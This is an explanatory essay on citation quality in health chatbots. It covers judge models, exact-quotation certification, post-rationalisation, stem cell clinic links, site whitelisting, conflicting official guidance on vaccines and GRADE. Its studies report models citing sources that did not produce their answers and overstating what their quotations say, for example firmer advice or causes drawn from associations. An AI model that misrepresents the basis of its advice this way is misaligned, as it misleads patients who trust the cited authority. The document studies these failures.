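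As the number of links grows, the judge is more likely to pass an unsupported statement, because one mistaken "yes" is enough. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant sources. If its mistakes are independent, a statement with two irrelevant sources has about a 10% chance of passing by mistake, and one with eight has about a 34% chance. The problem was small for GPT-4, which gave 1.7 sources per answer, but it would be serious for a summary with eight or nine.

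Raw agreement can also make a judge seem more reliable than it is. If 80% of pairs are unsupported, two judges who each randomly label 80% of pairs "unsupported" will agree on 68% of them. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, 88% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

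In MedCite, models agreed with doctors less than doctors agreed with one another on whether sources fully supported a statement. Agreement between doctors had a kappa of 0.83. The best model, a small one from Mistral, reached 0.62 with the doctors, GPT-4o reached 0.41, and two small models specialised in medical text scored below 0.3. VERICITE's judge is also a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. MedCite did not test that model, but its results are a reason to trust VERICITE's comparisons between conditions more than VERICITE's absolute figure of 27% to 41%.

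More recent judges seem better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Zhang and colleagues used, agreed with two human annotators at kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. Its task was easier, though, because it compared a sentence with a short quotation. The sample was only 70 cases, and both annotators were co-authors of the paper. Grok 4.3, used as a replacement judge, gave different verdicts fairly often, with a kappa of 0.65 between the two models.

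A second kind of check might catch some of a judge's mistakes. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into single claims and estimates support from two signals. The first is whether the retrieved text implies the claim, and the second is whether the claim is consistent with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as those between drugs and diseases. The second signal needs care because a claim can fit the graph and still have no support in the page that the patient would open.

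Judges can also miscount evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models give too much credit to repeated evidence from the same trial. Such a judge may count three papers on one aspirin trial as three confirmations, though they all describe the same patients.

### Sources behind a paywall

An automatic checker may have access only to the preview of a subscription article and mark a statement as unsupported even though the full text supports it. This could have had only a small effect on the results in the SourceCheckup preprint, because sites with a paywall supplied 3.4% of the working links from GPT-4 with web search, far too few to explain a rate of unsupported statements of about 30%. The problem could be larger for specialised tools that cite mainly journal articles, and their auditors would need subscriptions.

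Whether a statement should pass when its support is behind a paywall depends on the purpose of the audit. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool represents the literature correctly should read the full text. But a patient who can't read the source can't confirm the statement, so for her the citation fails even if it is accurate. An assistant for the public could avoid the problem by citing a free guideline or summary when one supports the same statement.

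### True statements without support

Wu and colleagues found that sources did not support about 30% of GPT-4o's statements, but an unsupported statement may still be true. The team measured support because doctors can disagree about whether a medical claim is true, but a reader can check what a source contains.

MedCite shows that a system can be less accurate even when sources support more of its statements. On PubMedQA, a set of questions based on research abstracts, GPT-4o answered from memory and the software then looked for papers to cite. It got 50.6% of the questions right, and the papers fully supported 75.9% of its statements. When GPT-4o read retrieved papers first and cited them as it wrote, it got 75.6% right, but support fell to 51.3%. A rule based only on support would therefore favour the system that got about half the questions wrong. This happens because a search can find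 a paper that supports a wrong statement, or a correct one that doesn't answer the question. When the software also searched for papers after the more accurate system had answered, support rose to 84.5% with no loss of accuracy, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

A system could run a judge before the patient sees the answer and delete the statements that fail. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose method unrelated to the medical VERICITE, checks each statement in a draft, discards the unsupported ones and writes the final answer from what remains. The researchers report better citations with no loss of correctness, but their results do not cover medical questions.

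Deleting unsupported statements from a health answer can remove true warnings. If the search for the aspirin question returns a page on heart attacks but misses the evidence on bleeding, the filter will keep the statement about aspirin's benefit and delete the warning about bleeding. It would be safer to search again for the missing evidence and, if that search also fails, keep the warning with a note that it has no source.

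## Exact quotations and the real basis of an answer

Patients cannot see a filter delete or keep statements, so they have to trust it. The assistant could instead copy the words that prove each claim and place them beside it. Zhang and colleagues call such an answer "verifiable by construction" because the reader can check it without opening another document. They argue mainly that this saves readers time, since one of the guidelines they used, on high blood pressure, fills more than 100 journal pages.

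### How the quotation test worked

The team used three American Heart Association guidelines, on preventing heart disease (2019), high blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026), and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections: a factual question, one describing a patient, and one about how to discuss the matter with a patient. The questions imitate those of nurses and other clinical staff, so they are tidier than what patients type.

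DeepSeek-V4-Flash then chose the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same text. Its choice included the subsection behind the question about 92% of the time. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a quotation to every clinical claim. The answers then went through four stages:

1. Claim: a language model picks out the sentences that state a checkable clinical claim.
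2. Citation: a program checks whether a citation covers the claim. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Verbatim match: a program looks for the quotation in the cited section. It ignores differences in capitals, dashes and similar formatting, and it accepts an ellipsis.
4. Support: a judge model reads the question, the claim and the matching quotations, and decides whether the quotations prove every point of the claim.

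The main score is the certified claim rate:

certified claim rate = claims that their verbatim quotations fully support ÷ all claims

A claim lowers this rate if it has no citation, if the quotation is altered, or if the quotation proves only part of the claim.

The rule on ellipses is too loose for health answers. It accepts a quotation if the pieces on either side of the dots appear in the section in the right order. The Task Force's 2022 statement "recommends against initiating low-dose aspirin use" in people aged 60 or older. A model could replace "against" with three dots and still pass the verbatim check. The strongest models rarely used ellipses, but a developer who adopts this test should forbid ellipses.

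### Real quotations that prove too little

Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 645 of its 658 claims (98.0%), but the quotations fully supported only 244 of its claims (37.1%). GPT-5.4 attached a matching quotation to 527 of its 536 claims (98.3%), and the quotations fully supported 405 of its claims (75.6%).

| Model | Claims | With a verbatim quotation | Certified claim rate | Supported after a second search |
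|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Small models often failed before the support stage. Nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the guideline, and the model tended to add an uncited closing summary. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer, so readers can't tell which claim each one belongs to.

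The larger models mostly failed by adding details that their quotations didn't contain. For example, GLM-5.2's answer recommended two statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) at stated doses and included the claim that they can cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation named the drugs and the patients but gave neither the doses nor the percentage. A reader would have to open the guideline to confirm the dose.

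Quotations fully supported 77% of the GPT-5.4 claims that carried one, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 wrote shorter sentences, which are easier to prove, but that explains only a little of the difference. If Claude's claims had had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, its figure would have been about 45%.

The wording of the instructions mattered more. The original instructions asked for a "SHORT" passage. When the team asked instead for a passage that supports every point, the certified claim rate rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and the quotations grew by about a quarter on average. Some of Claude's gain may be chance, since its rate was about 43% in two repeats of the original test. Still, a developer could get much of this improvement by changing one sentence of the instructions.

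### What the second search recovered

The team had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the guideline sections each model had read for evidence missing from its quotations. The search covered claims that went beyond the quotations that partly supported them. Claude Opus 5 had 345 such claims, and the search found the missing evidence for 316. Together with the 244 claims that its quotations fully supported, that makes 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The same search raised GPT-5.4's share to 92.7%, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 percentage points to about 8.

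Claude had therefore seldom gone beyond the guidelines, and its main fault was quoting too little of them. The recovered figures may be slightly too high, because the same model found the extra passages and judged them sufficient, while a program confirmed only that their words were in the guideline.

The remaining 98 claims are more worrying. Thirteen had no matching quotation, and for another 31 the missing evidence was never found. In the other 54, Claude overstated what it quoted, by making the advice firmer (40), widening the group of patients (9), or turning an association into a cause (5). Quoting more can't correct an overstatement, but it can help readers notice it. A patient who reads "you should take this" beside a guideline's "may be reasonable" can see the difference without medical training, whereas a link alone would have hidden it.

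A certified claim can still be bad advice. Zhang and colleagues point out that the quoted source may be outdated. Their questions were also close to a best case, because the guidelines contained the answers. The first sentence of the aspirin answer, on non-fatal heart attacks, would easily be certified, even though the answer leaves out the Task Force's conclusion for people aged 67.

### A source that agrees and a source the model used

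The second search also can't show where a claim came from, because it ran after the model had answered. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should start aspirin from 12 weeks, but the passage it quoted didn't include the timing. The model may have taken the timing from elsewhere in the guideline or learned it in training. Finding it in the guideline would confirm the claim but wouldn't show where the model got it.

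Worledge and colleagues make this gap precise by defining two kinds of attribution. Whether a source is corroborative depends only on the statement and the source, so the same source would confirm the same sentence equally well if another model wrote it. A contributive source is defined relative to a particular model. The test compares a model trained on a collection *D* with the same model trained on *D* without the source *s*. In one version, *s* contributed if the second model's answer no longer confirms the statement. Retraining a large model for every document would take too much computation, so existing methods only estimate the effect.

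That definition covers training data, but most health assistants that provide links also fetch pages when someone asks a question. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation to such a page as faithful if the system retrieved the source, the source supports the claim, and the source had a causal effect on the claim. The paper uses the term "post-rationalisation" for the failure in which the model answers from memory and then cites a retrieved page that seems to fit.

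As with the sentence linked to the aspirin reprint, the answer looks the same whether the model read the page or already knew the fact. Citations that the system adds after the answer is complete are unfaithful by design, while those the model writes as it answers may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

### Testing what a model relied on

Since a finished answer doesn't show how the model produced it, researchers change the input and observe how the output changes. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command-R+, which Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They took a few words from an answer, such as an actor's name, added them to a document that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. When the same wording reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document came from an unrelated question, and 57% of the time if the model had previously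 classified it as relevant but not cited it.

Wallat and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Command-R+ cited an average of three documents per statement, so it could have added a citation to the doctored document and still relied on a genuine source.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a doctored passage only in place of the original. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the summary instead. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions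 based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

These tests show that matching words can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may well have taken its answer about Ledger from the right article and then cited the wrong one. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the source of the answer directly by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false fact, and its memory if it repeats the original.

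Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Among the five models from one family, the rate generally rose with size. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. The rate of claims from memory depended on how believable the false date was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century.

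These figures don't transfer directly to health assistants because the questions were not medical and the models were far smaller than those behind the main chatbots. The larger models tested also sometimes gave a better response. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model's answer included the date in the passage, the date learned in training, and a warning that the source looked wrong. A patient whose assistant has retrieved outdated advice would benefit from such a warning.

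Abbas and colleagues also found that standard support checkers were no better than chance at spotting the claims that came from the model's memory. The edited passages in their test contradicted those claims, so a checker that compared the dates carefully should have detected the conflict, and an exact quotation would have made it obvious. The test therefore shows something narrower than the structural weakness they describe. The structural problem arises with unedited pages, because when memory and source agree, comparing the two texts cannot show which one the model used.

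### How a model comes to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the origin of its citations. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the opening bracket of a citation became more or less likely.

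The model's choice to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. With the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the link between the two mentions of "Uganda" mattered a great deal. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, but they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't test how far the two processes overlap.

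If larger assistants cite in a similar way, they would cite an old guideline about as often as its replacement. The Task Force's 2016 and 2022 statements both mention aspirin and heart disease, so an assistant that only matches names can't determine which one is current.

Developers can run a simpler test on their own systems. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one retrieved document at a time and records whether the answer or its citations change. This test can miss a source the model used, because another page may contain the same fact. Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages was a weak way to tell which claims came from the model's memory. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

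### Whether the real basis matters if the proof holds

One view is that patients need evidence for an answer and don't need to know how it was produced. A doctor who remembers a dose and then looks up the guideline page has still given the patient a good source to check. Worledge and colleagues note that a few corroborating sources may be enough for answering questions. Adding citations after writing the answer can also improve them, as it did for GPT-4o in the MedCite tests. A rule that allowed only faithful citations would forbid adding them afterwards.

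The opposing view is that a search for agreement will usually find some. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it did not produce the claim it agrees with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a statement has an 80% chance of being true, and that a search finds a supporting page for 95% of true statements and 60% of false ones. Once the search succeeds, the chance that the statement is true is

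(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 0.86

The citation has raised the probability that the statement is true by only six percentage points. If the search found support for just 5% of false statements, the same citation would raise that probability to almost 99%.

Medical literature is probably closer to the first case, because it is vast and full of outdated advice. The MedCite results also suggest this, since most of the statements GPT-4o made from memory had supporting sources even though about half its answers were wrong.

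Even so, "lacks confirmatory power" is too strong. If the Task Force's current statement confirms a remembered claim, it is good evidence even if the model found it after writing the claim. The weakness comes from searching only for agreement, which can also affect answers with faithful citations. A model that searches for "benefits of aspirin" before writing may read the results closely and cite them faithfully, but never find the evidence on bleeding. The outdated 2016 advice is just as wrong for the 67-year-old woman if the model actually read it.

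For her, then, a search that could turn up disagreement matters more than a faithful citation. A system that checks "starting aspirin is an individual decision in your sixties" by looking for matching text will probably find the 2016 reprint. If it searches for current advice on starting aspirin at 67, it should find the 2022 statement, which reveals the error even though the search came after the answer. Worledge and colleagues make the related point that a claim about how well a drug works may need all the relevant studies behind it.

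Faithfulness still matters because of what a citation implies. Wallat and colleagues argue that medical documents are hard for users to assess, so users should be able to rely on the credibility of the source. That works only if the source shaped the answer. Otherwise, the Task Force's name gives authority to advice that came from unknown training text, and a reader may also trust the sentences around the citation because of it. A page found after the answer was written would also be hard to describe as the "basis for such recommendations", the phrase in US law on clinical software.

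Wallat and colleagues propose that when a model answers from memory, it should either omit the citation or list "model memory" as the source. Nobody can yet reliably identify which sentences come from memory. The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tried detected information the model had stored, whether or not the model used it, and was too inaccurate to act on. But the developer always knows whether the software retrieved a source before or after it wrote the answer. A health assistant could already label each source "read before answering" or "found afterwards", and the second label would show the patient that the page had no part in forming the advice.

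## Who wrote the source and what they gain

A label such as "read before answering" doesn't show a patient who wrote the page. For example, a father might ask a chatbot whether stem cells could help his daughter, who has cerebral palsy. The chatbot replies that stem cell infusions improve movement in children with the condition, and links to a page owned by a clinic that sells the infusions. The link works, the page contains that exact sentence, and the model did read it before answering.

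The exchange is fictional, but real systems have used such pages. *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (The Niche, May 2024) described an AI Overview on stem cells for cerebral palsy that was largely wrong and seemed to take some of its material from a for-profit clinic in Ukraine.

The seller may also have no relevant training. According to Medical Xpress (2023), chiropractors and homeopaths have started offering stem cell therapy, and orthopaedic clinics may treat conditions outside their staff's training. Some patients have suffered infections or gone blind. A program that only checked the page for the title "Dr" would accept many of these sellers.

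### Stem cell clinics among the sources

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) reports how often chatbots link to for-profit businesses selling treatments. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the answers contained 5,025 links. The businesses supplied 23.4% of the links, about two per answer on average. Research institutions supplied 49.1%, and government and other public institutions supplied 3.7%.

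The share of for-profit links was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The questions were the same, so the differences probably come from how each system searches and which pages it keeps, which developers can change. The figures count links, not errors, so they don't show that Grok gave the best answers. A chatbot could also link to a clinic while warning against it. But Snyder described the chatbots as presenting information as "a sort of ground truth", with a small link to a source that looked reputable, which suggests that such warnings were not the usual pattern.

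About 200 of the for-profit links (17.3%) led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that doesn't involve stem cells and that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. If so, the clinics had no stake or evident expertise in the treatment they described, and wrote about it to attract customers for something else.

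A test of drug advertising suggests that telling a model which pages come from sellers is not enough to prevent them from influencing its answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports results for 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advert raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A clinic's page usually has no such label, so its influence may be greater.

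A sensible rule would be to accept a seller's page as evidence for the seller's own product only if an independent body has reviewed it. This would allow the official leaflets that drug makers write for their products, since a regulator reviews those before approving them. When the question is whether a treatment works, it would be safer to keep sellers' pages out of the model's input, but a total ban would go too far, since a clinic is the best source for its own prices.

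### What Google's summaries cite

SE Ranking, which produced the largest count of sources for everyday health searches, sells tools that help websites track and improve their visibility in search results and AI answers. It promotes those tools in the article that reports its findings. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) describes 50,807 German-language health searches that the firm ran from Berlin in December 2025. Google's AI Overviews contained 465,823 citations, of which 20,621 (4.43%) went to YouTube, more than to any other site. NDR, a public broadcaster, came second with 3.04%, and MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, third with 2.08%. YouTube came eleventh in Google's ordinary results for the same searches.

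The firm classed only 34.45% of the citations as coming from more reliable sources. Academic journals supplied 0.48% and German government institutions 0.39%.

Those categories are flawed. By the firm's own figures, the government health portal gesundheitsinformation.de received 6.4% of the citations that went to the ten most-cited sites. That is about 1.25% of all citations, roughly three times the share for German government institutions, so the firm must have counted the portal in another category. The "more reliable" group also includes online pharmacies and private clinics, so a clinic selling stem cells could have counted as reliable. Deda also writes that YouTube received 3.5 times as many citations as Netdoktor, a consumer health portal, but the ratio based on the counts is 2.7.

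According to TechSpot, Google replied that AI Overviews draw on credible information "regardless of format" and that many hospitals and medical professionals publish on YouTube. It added that one German-language study can't be generalised to the whole world, and that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels. Google is right that YouTube hosts videos and doesn't make them, so the 4.43% is weak evidence of who made them. But the 25 videos make up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and SE Ranking did not classify the rest.

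MSD Manuals shows another problem with rating whole websites. Deda calls it evidence-based and non-commercial, yet its publisher is the drug maker Merck. Merck gains little from a page on appendicitis, but it could gain from a page on HPV vaccination because it makes an HPV vaccine. A single score for each site can't capture this difference, because a conflict of interest depends on the statement as well as the publisher.

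*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed academic audit, examined 1,508 real search queries about baby care and pregnancy. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries and Featured Snippets, which are passages that Google copies from a web page, for 33%. Both drew most often on health and wellness sites, though snippets also drew heavily on business and shopping sites. Hu and colleagues rated the credibility of the most-cited tenth of domains by hand, and sites with low or medium credibility accounted for nearly half of the citations.

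When an overview and a snippet appeared together, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases, so a pregnant woman could see two conflicting answers on one screen, each with a source. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included any medical safeguard, such as a suggestion to talk to a doctor. Reassuringly, wording a question positively or negatively did not push the overviews towards the answer that the wording implied.

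### Vouching for publishers

The Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, introduced the HON code in 1996 to certify health websites. A site that wanted the seal had to state its authors' qualifications, give sources and dates, justify claims about treatments, disclose its funding and separate advertising from editorial content. The same information would help in judging a stem cell clinic's website. But reviewers mainly checked whether a site followed these rules, and they could not confirm that every medical statement was right. The foundation closed in December 2022, though old pages may still display the seal. An assistant that treated it as a mark of quality would be relying on a check that nobody now carries out.

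In the UK, the Patient Information Forum, a membership organisation for producers of health information, runs the PIF TICK certification scheme. Its assessors judge how an organisation produces its material against ten criteria, including up-to-date evidence, patient involvement and plain language. This is a stronger check than disclosure, because a publisher with a good process should make fewer mistakes and correct them sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular page is accurate. Organisations have to apply for the tick, so its absence doesn't count against a small charity or a foreign hospital.

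The US National Academy of Medicine took a third approach in 2021, when it published principles for identifying credible health sources on social media. Under these principles, sources should base their information on science, limit the influence of conflicts of interest, and be open about their limitations and errors. YouTube uses the principles to decide which channels receive a health-source label. The first labels went to institutions such as hospitals and government bodies, and YouTube later let licensed doctors and nurses apply. Microsoft also applies the principles to Copilot's sources.

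YouTube's label describes the channel and doesn't certify what anyone says in a video, so a licensed surgeon can qualify and then talk about nutrition. Google, which owns YouTube, could still help with the problem in the German searches by restricting the videos behind its health summaries to labelled channels. In SE Ranking's sample, 21 of the 25 most-cited videos already carried a note that a licensed or trusted source had made them.

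*American Family Physician*, the journal of a respected medical society, would probably qualify under all three schemes, even though its reprint of outdated aspirin advice misled the 67-year-old woman. A publisher's standards can also change after a reviewer has approved it. Hu and colleagues note that Healthline, which earlier researchers rated highly, has published AI-generated articles.

### Restricting the search to approved sites

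Consumer Reports advises patients to tell the chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. This is worth doing, but the model may not follow the instruction. A developer can enforce the restriction by limiting retrieval to a list of approved sites.

In March 2025, Masanneck's team measured the effect of limiting which sites a model can search, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. The team used 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology, half of them factual and half describing a patient. Three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, answered each question four times with the whole web available and four times with the search limited to the academy's site and its journals' site. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which system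 had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

| Perplexity model | Correct with the open web | Correct with approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The restriction raised correctness by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the weakest model gained the most. When Sonar could search the open web, its answers had half the odds of a higher rating if they cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal. Hard questions may lead to both poor sources and poor answers, so that link alone wouldn't prove that one causes the other. The experiment is stronger evidence because the questions stayed the same and only the permitted sites changed.

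The gain is still close to a best case, because the questions came from the academy's guidelines and the approved sites were the ones that publish those guidelines, so the list was certain to contain the answers. OpenEvidence, which searches only biomedical literature and never cited a nonprofessional source, was correct 82.5% of the time, barely better than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro with the whole web. The comparison is rough because the products run on different models, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from finding the right guideline and less from avoiding bad websites.

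No one can know in advance which two sites will answer a question put to a general health assistant. Its list of allowed sites would need to cover everything from rashes to rare cancers, and a list that long would bring back outdated and conflicting pages. With a short list, many searches would find nothing, and the model might then answer from memory, giving the user no source instead of a weak one.

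Lists of approved sources also exclude people who know a great deal. A charity run by families affected by a rare disease may have the best practical information about living with it, but no accreditation. People who read in languages with few large medical publishers would lose the most. Whoever keeps the list gains power over what millions of people read, which gives publishers a reason to lobby for a place on it.

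For expensive, unproven treatments, limiting searches to approved sites seems well worth these drawbacks. A search about cerebral palsy loses very little by leaving out stem cell clinics. The case is weaker for ordinary questions, where assistants could keep most of the benefit by preferring approved sites and using other pages when those sites have no answer. The most serious drawback is that when an approved source changes its position, every assistant that depends on it can change too.

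### When official sources disagree

For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies show no link between childhood vaccines and autism. In November 2025, the agency rewrote the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) and Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), both fiercely critical of the change, reported the new position. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk, citing an agreement with a senator.

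An assistant could therefore have found an exact quotation on that page to support either position, and both would have come from an official source that would be on nearly any approved list.

The CDC's defenders reasonably argue that research into vaccine injuries is legitimate, because vaccines do occasionally injure people and no study can rule out every possible effect. The agency also answers to an elected government, while a medical society answers to its members. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has objected that the American Academy of Pediatrics takes money from vaccine makers. Anyone who asks what a stem cell clinic gains should be willing to ask the same about a medical society.

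But the first argument would rule out every claim of "no link", about anything, because no study can exclude every conceivable effect. Large studies can instead limit how big an effect could be. In 2019, Hviid and colleagues studied 657,461 Danish children and found that the rate of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was 0.93 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The upper end of that interval is an increase of about 2%. Industry donations to American paediatricians also can't explain why the World Health Organization has reached the same conclusion about autism.

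Events since then have not strengthened the CDC's case. President Trump blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and issued an order on them, but *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. The same month, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that Kennedy had made false, misleading and baseless statements about vaccines and autism. In November, the health department announced more research into possible vaccine injuries. Some medical organisations questioned how the public would perceive it, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). Their worry has some basis, because an official investigation can make a risk seem established before anyone has found it. KFF's *Rare or Unverified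 Outcomes Shape Vaccine Safety and Gender Care Debates* (2026) gives an earlier example, a federal memo about deaths allegedly caused by covid vaccines.

Some doctors have already stopped recommending the CDC as a source. In KFF Health News' *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026), a Massachusetts paediatrician who used to send worried families to the agency's website said it had become "a completely unreputable source of information". By then, Kennedy had dismissed every member of the agency's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics. In July, KFF (2026) found the public divided over whether to trust federal health agencies. Trust in the CDC had fallen a long way since 2020, a decline that began well before Kennedy took office, but it had held steady over the previous six months.

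The White House launched its chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026 with a promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026) writes in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped in its development. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. Gounder (2026) reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies run by Kennedy, who said on the day of the launch that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

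*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on its first day the chatbot used official records to contradict Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020 election. A day later, it declined to answer the same question, although it still used official statistics to reject his claim about record inflation. Nobody outside the government knew whether officials had changed its settings. Many government offices keep their own records, so one office's records can be used to correct another's. That protection is weaker when the same administration controls both the documents and the software that selects them.

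How an assistant for the public should handle these conflicts depends on what the sources disagree about. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended covid vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the CDC left the decision to parents and doctors. The two bodies differed over whether the benefit justified a recommendation for every child, and a parent deserves to see both positions with their dates. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact with extensive evidence, so presenting the two sides as equals would mislead. The assistant should answer that large studies have found no link, cite them directly, and mention that the CDC changed its page in November 2025 without new evidence of a link. A parent who later comes across the CDC page will then know why it differs.

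## How strong the evidence behind a source is

A publisher with nothing to sell may still have only weak studies to report. A government health institute might have one page that sums up a dozen large trials and another about a promising result in mice. If a health assistant cites both with only a link, the links look the same to the patient. The pages may explain how far to trust each finding, but the patient has to open them to see that explanation.

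*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) as the most widely used method for judging evidence in medicine. GRADE rates certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation separately. Certainty is how confident one can be that a body of studies gives the true size of an effect, and strength is how firmly a panel advises for or against an action. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that the guidance on GRADE had become disorganised and partly out of date after 20 years of papers. The *BMJ* therefore published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven articles.

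### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

A panel first writes down its question, specifying the people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes. For aspirin, the people are adults who have never had a heart attack or stroke, the treatment is a low daily dose, and the comparison is no aspirin. The outcomes include heart attacks, strokes, serious bleeding and death.

The panel then rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can provide strong evidence for one outcome and weak evidence for another. The Task Force had 11 trials on non-fatal heart attacks, but so few participants died of gastrointestinal bleeding that it could not tell whether aspirin makes such deaths more common. The overall rating is usually the lowest given to any outcome critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* A single label for a whole page could therefore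 be wrong for many of the sentences that cite the page.

Randomised trials start at high certainty because chance decides who gets the treatment. Observational studies start at low certainty because people who take a treatment tend to differ in other ways from people who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. They cite a study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies that found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Perforations hardly ever happen on their own, so the study could give high certainty without a comparison group.

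There are five reasons to rate certainty down:

- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws that could distort the results, such as doctors knowing who received the treatment.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is wide, often because few people had the outcome.
- Indirectness: the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
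- Publication bias: researchers or companies have probably left disappointing results unpublished.

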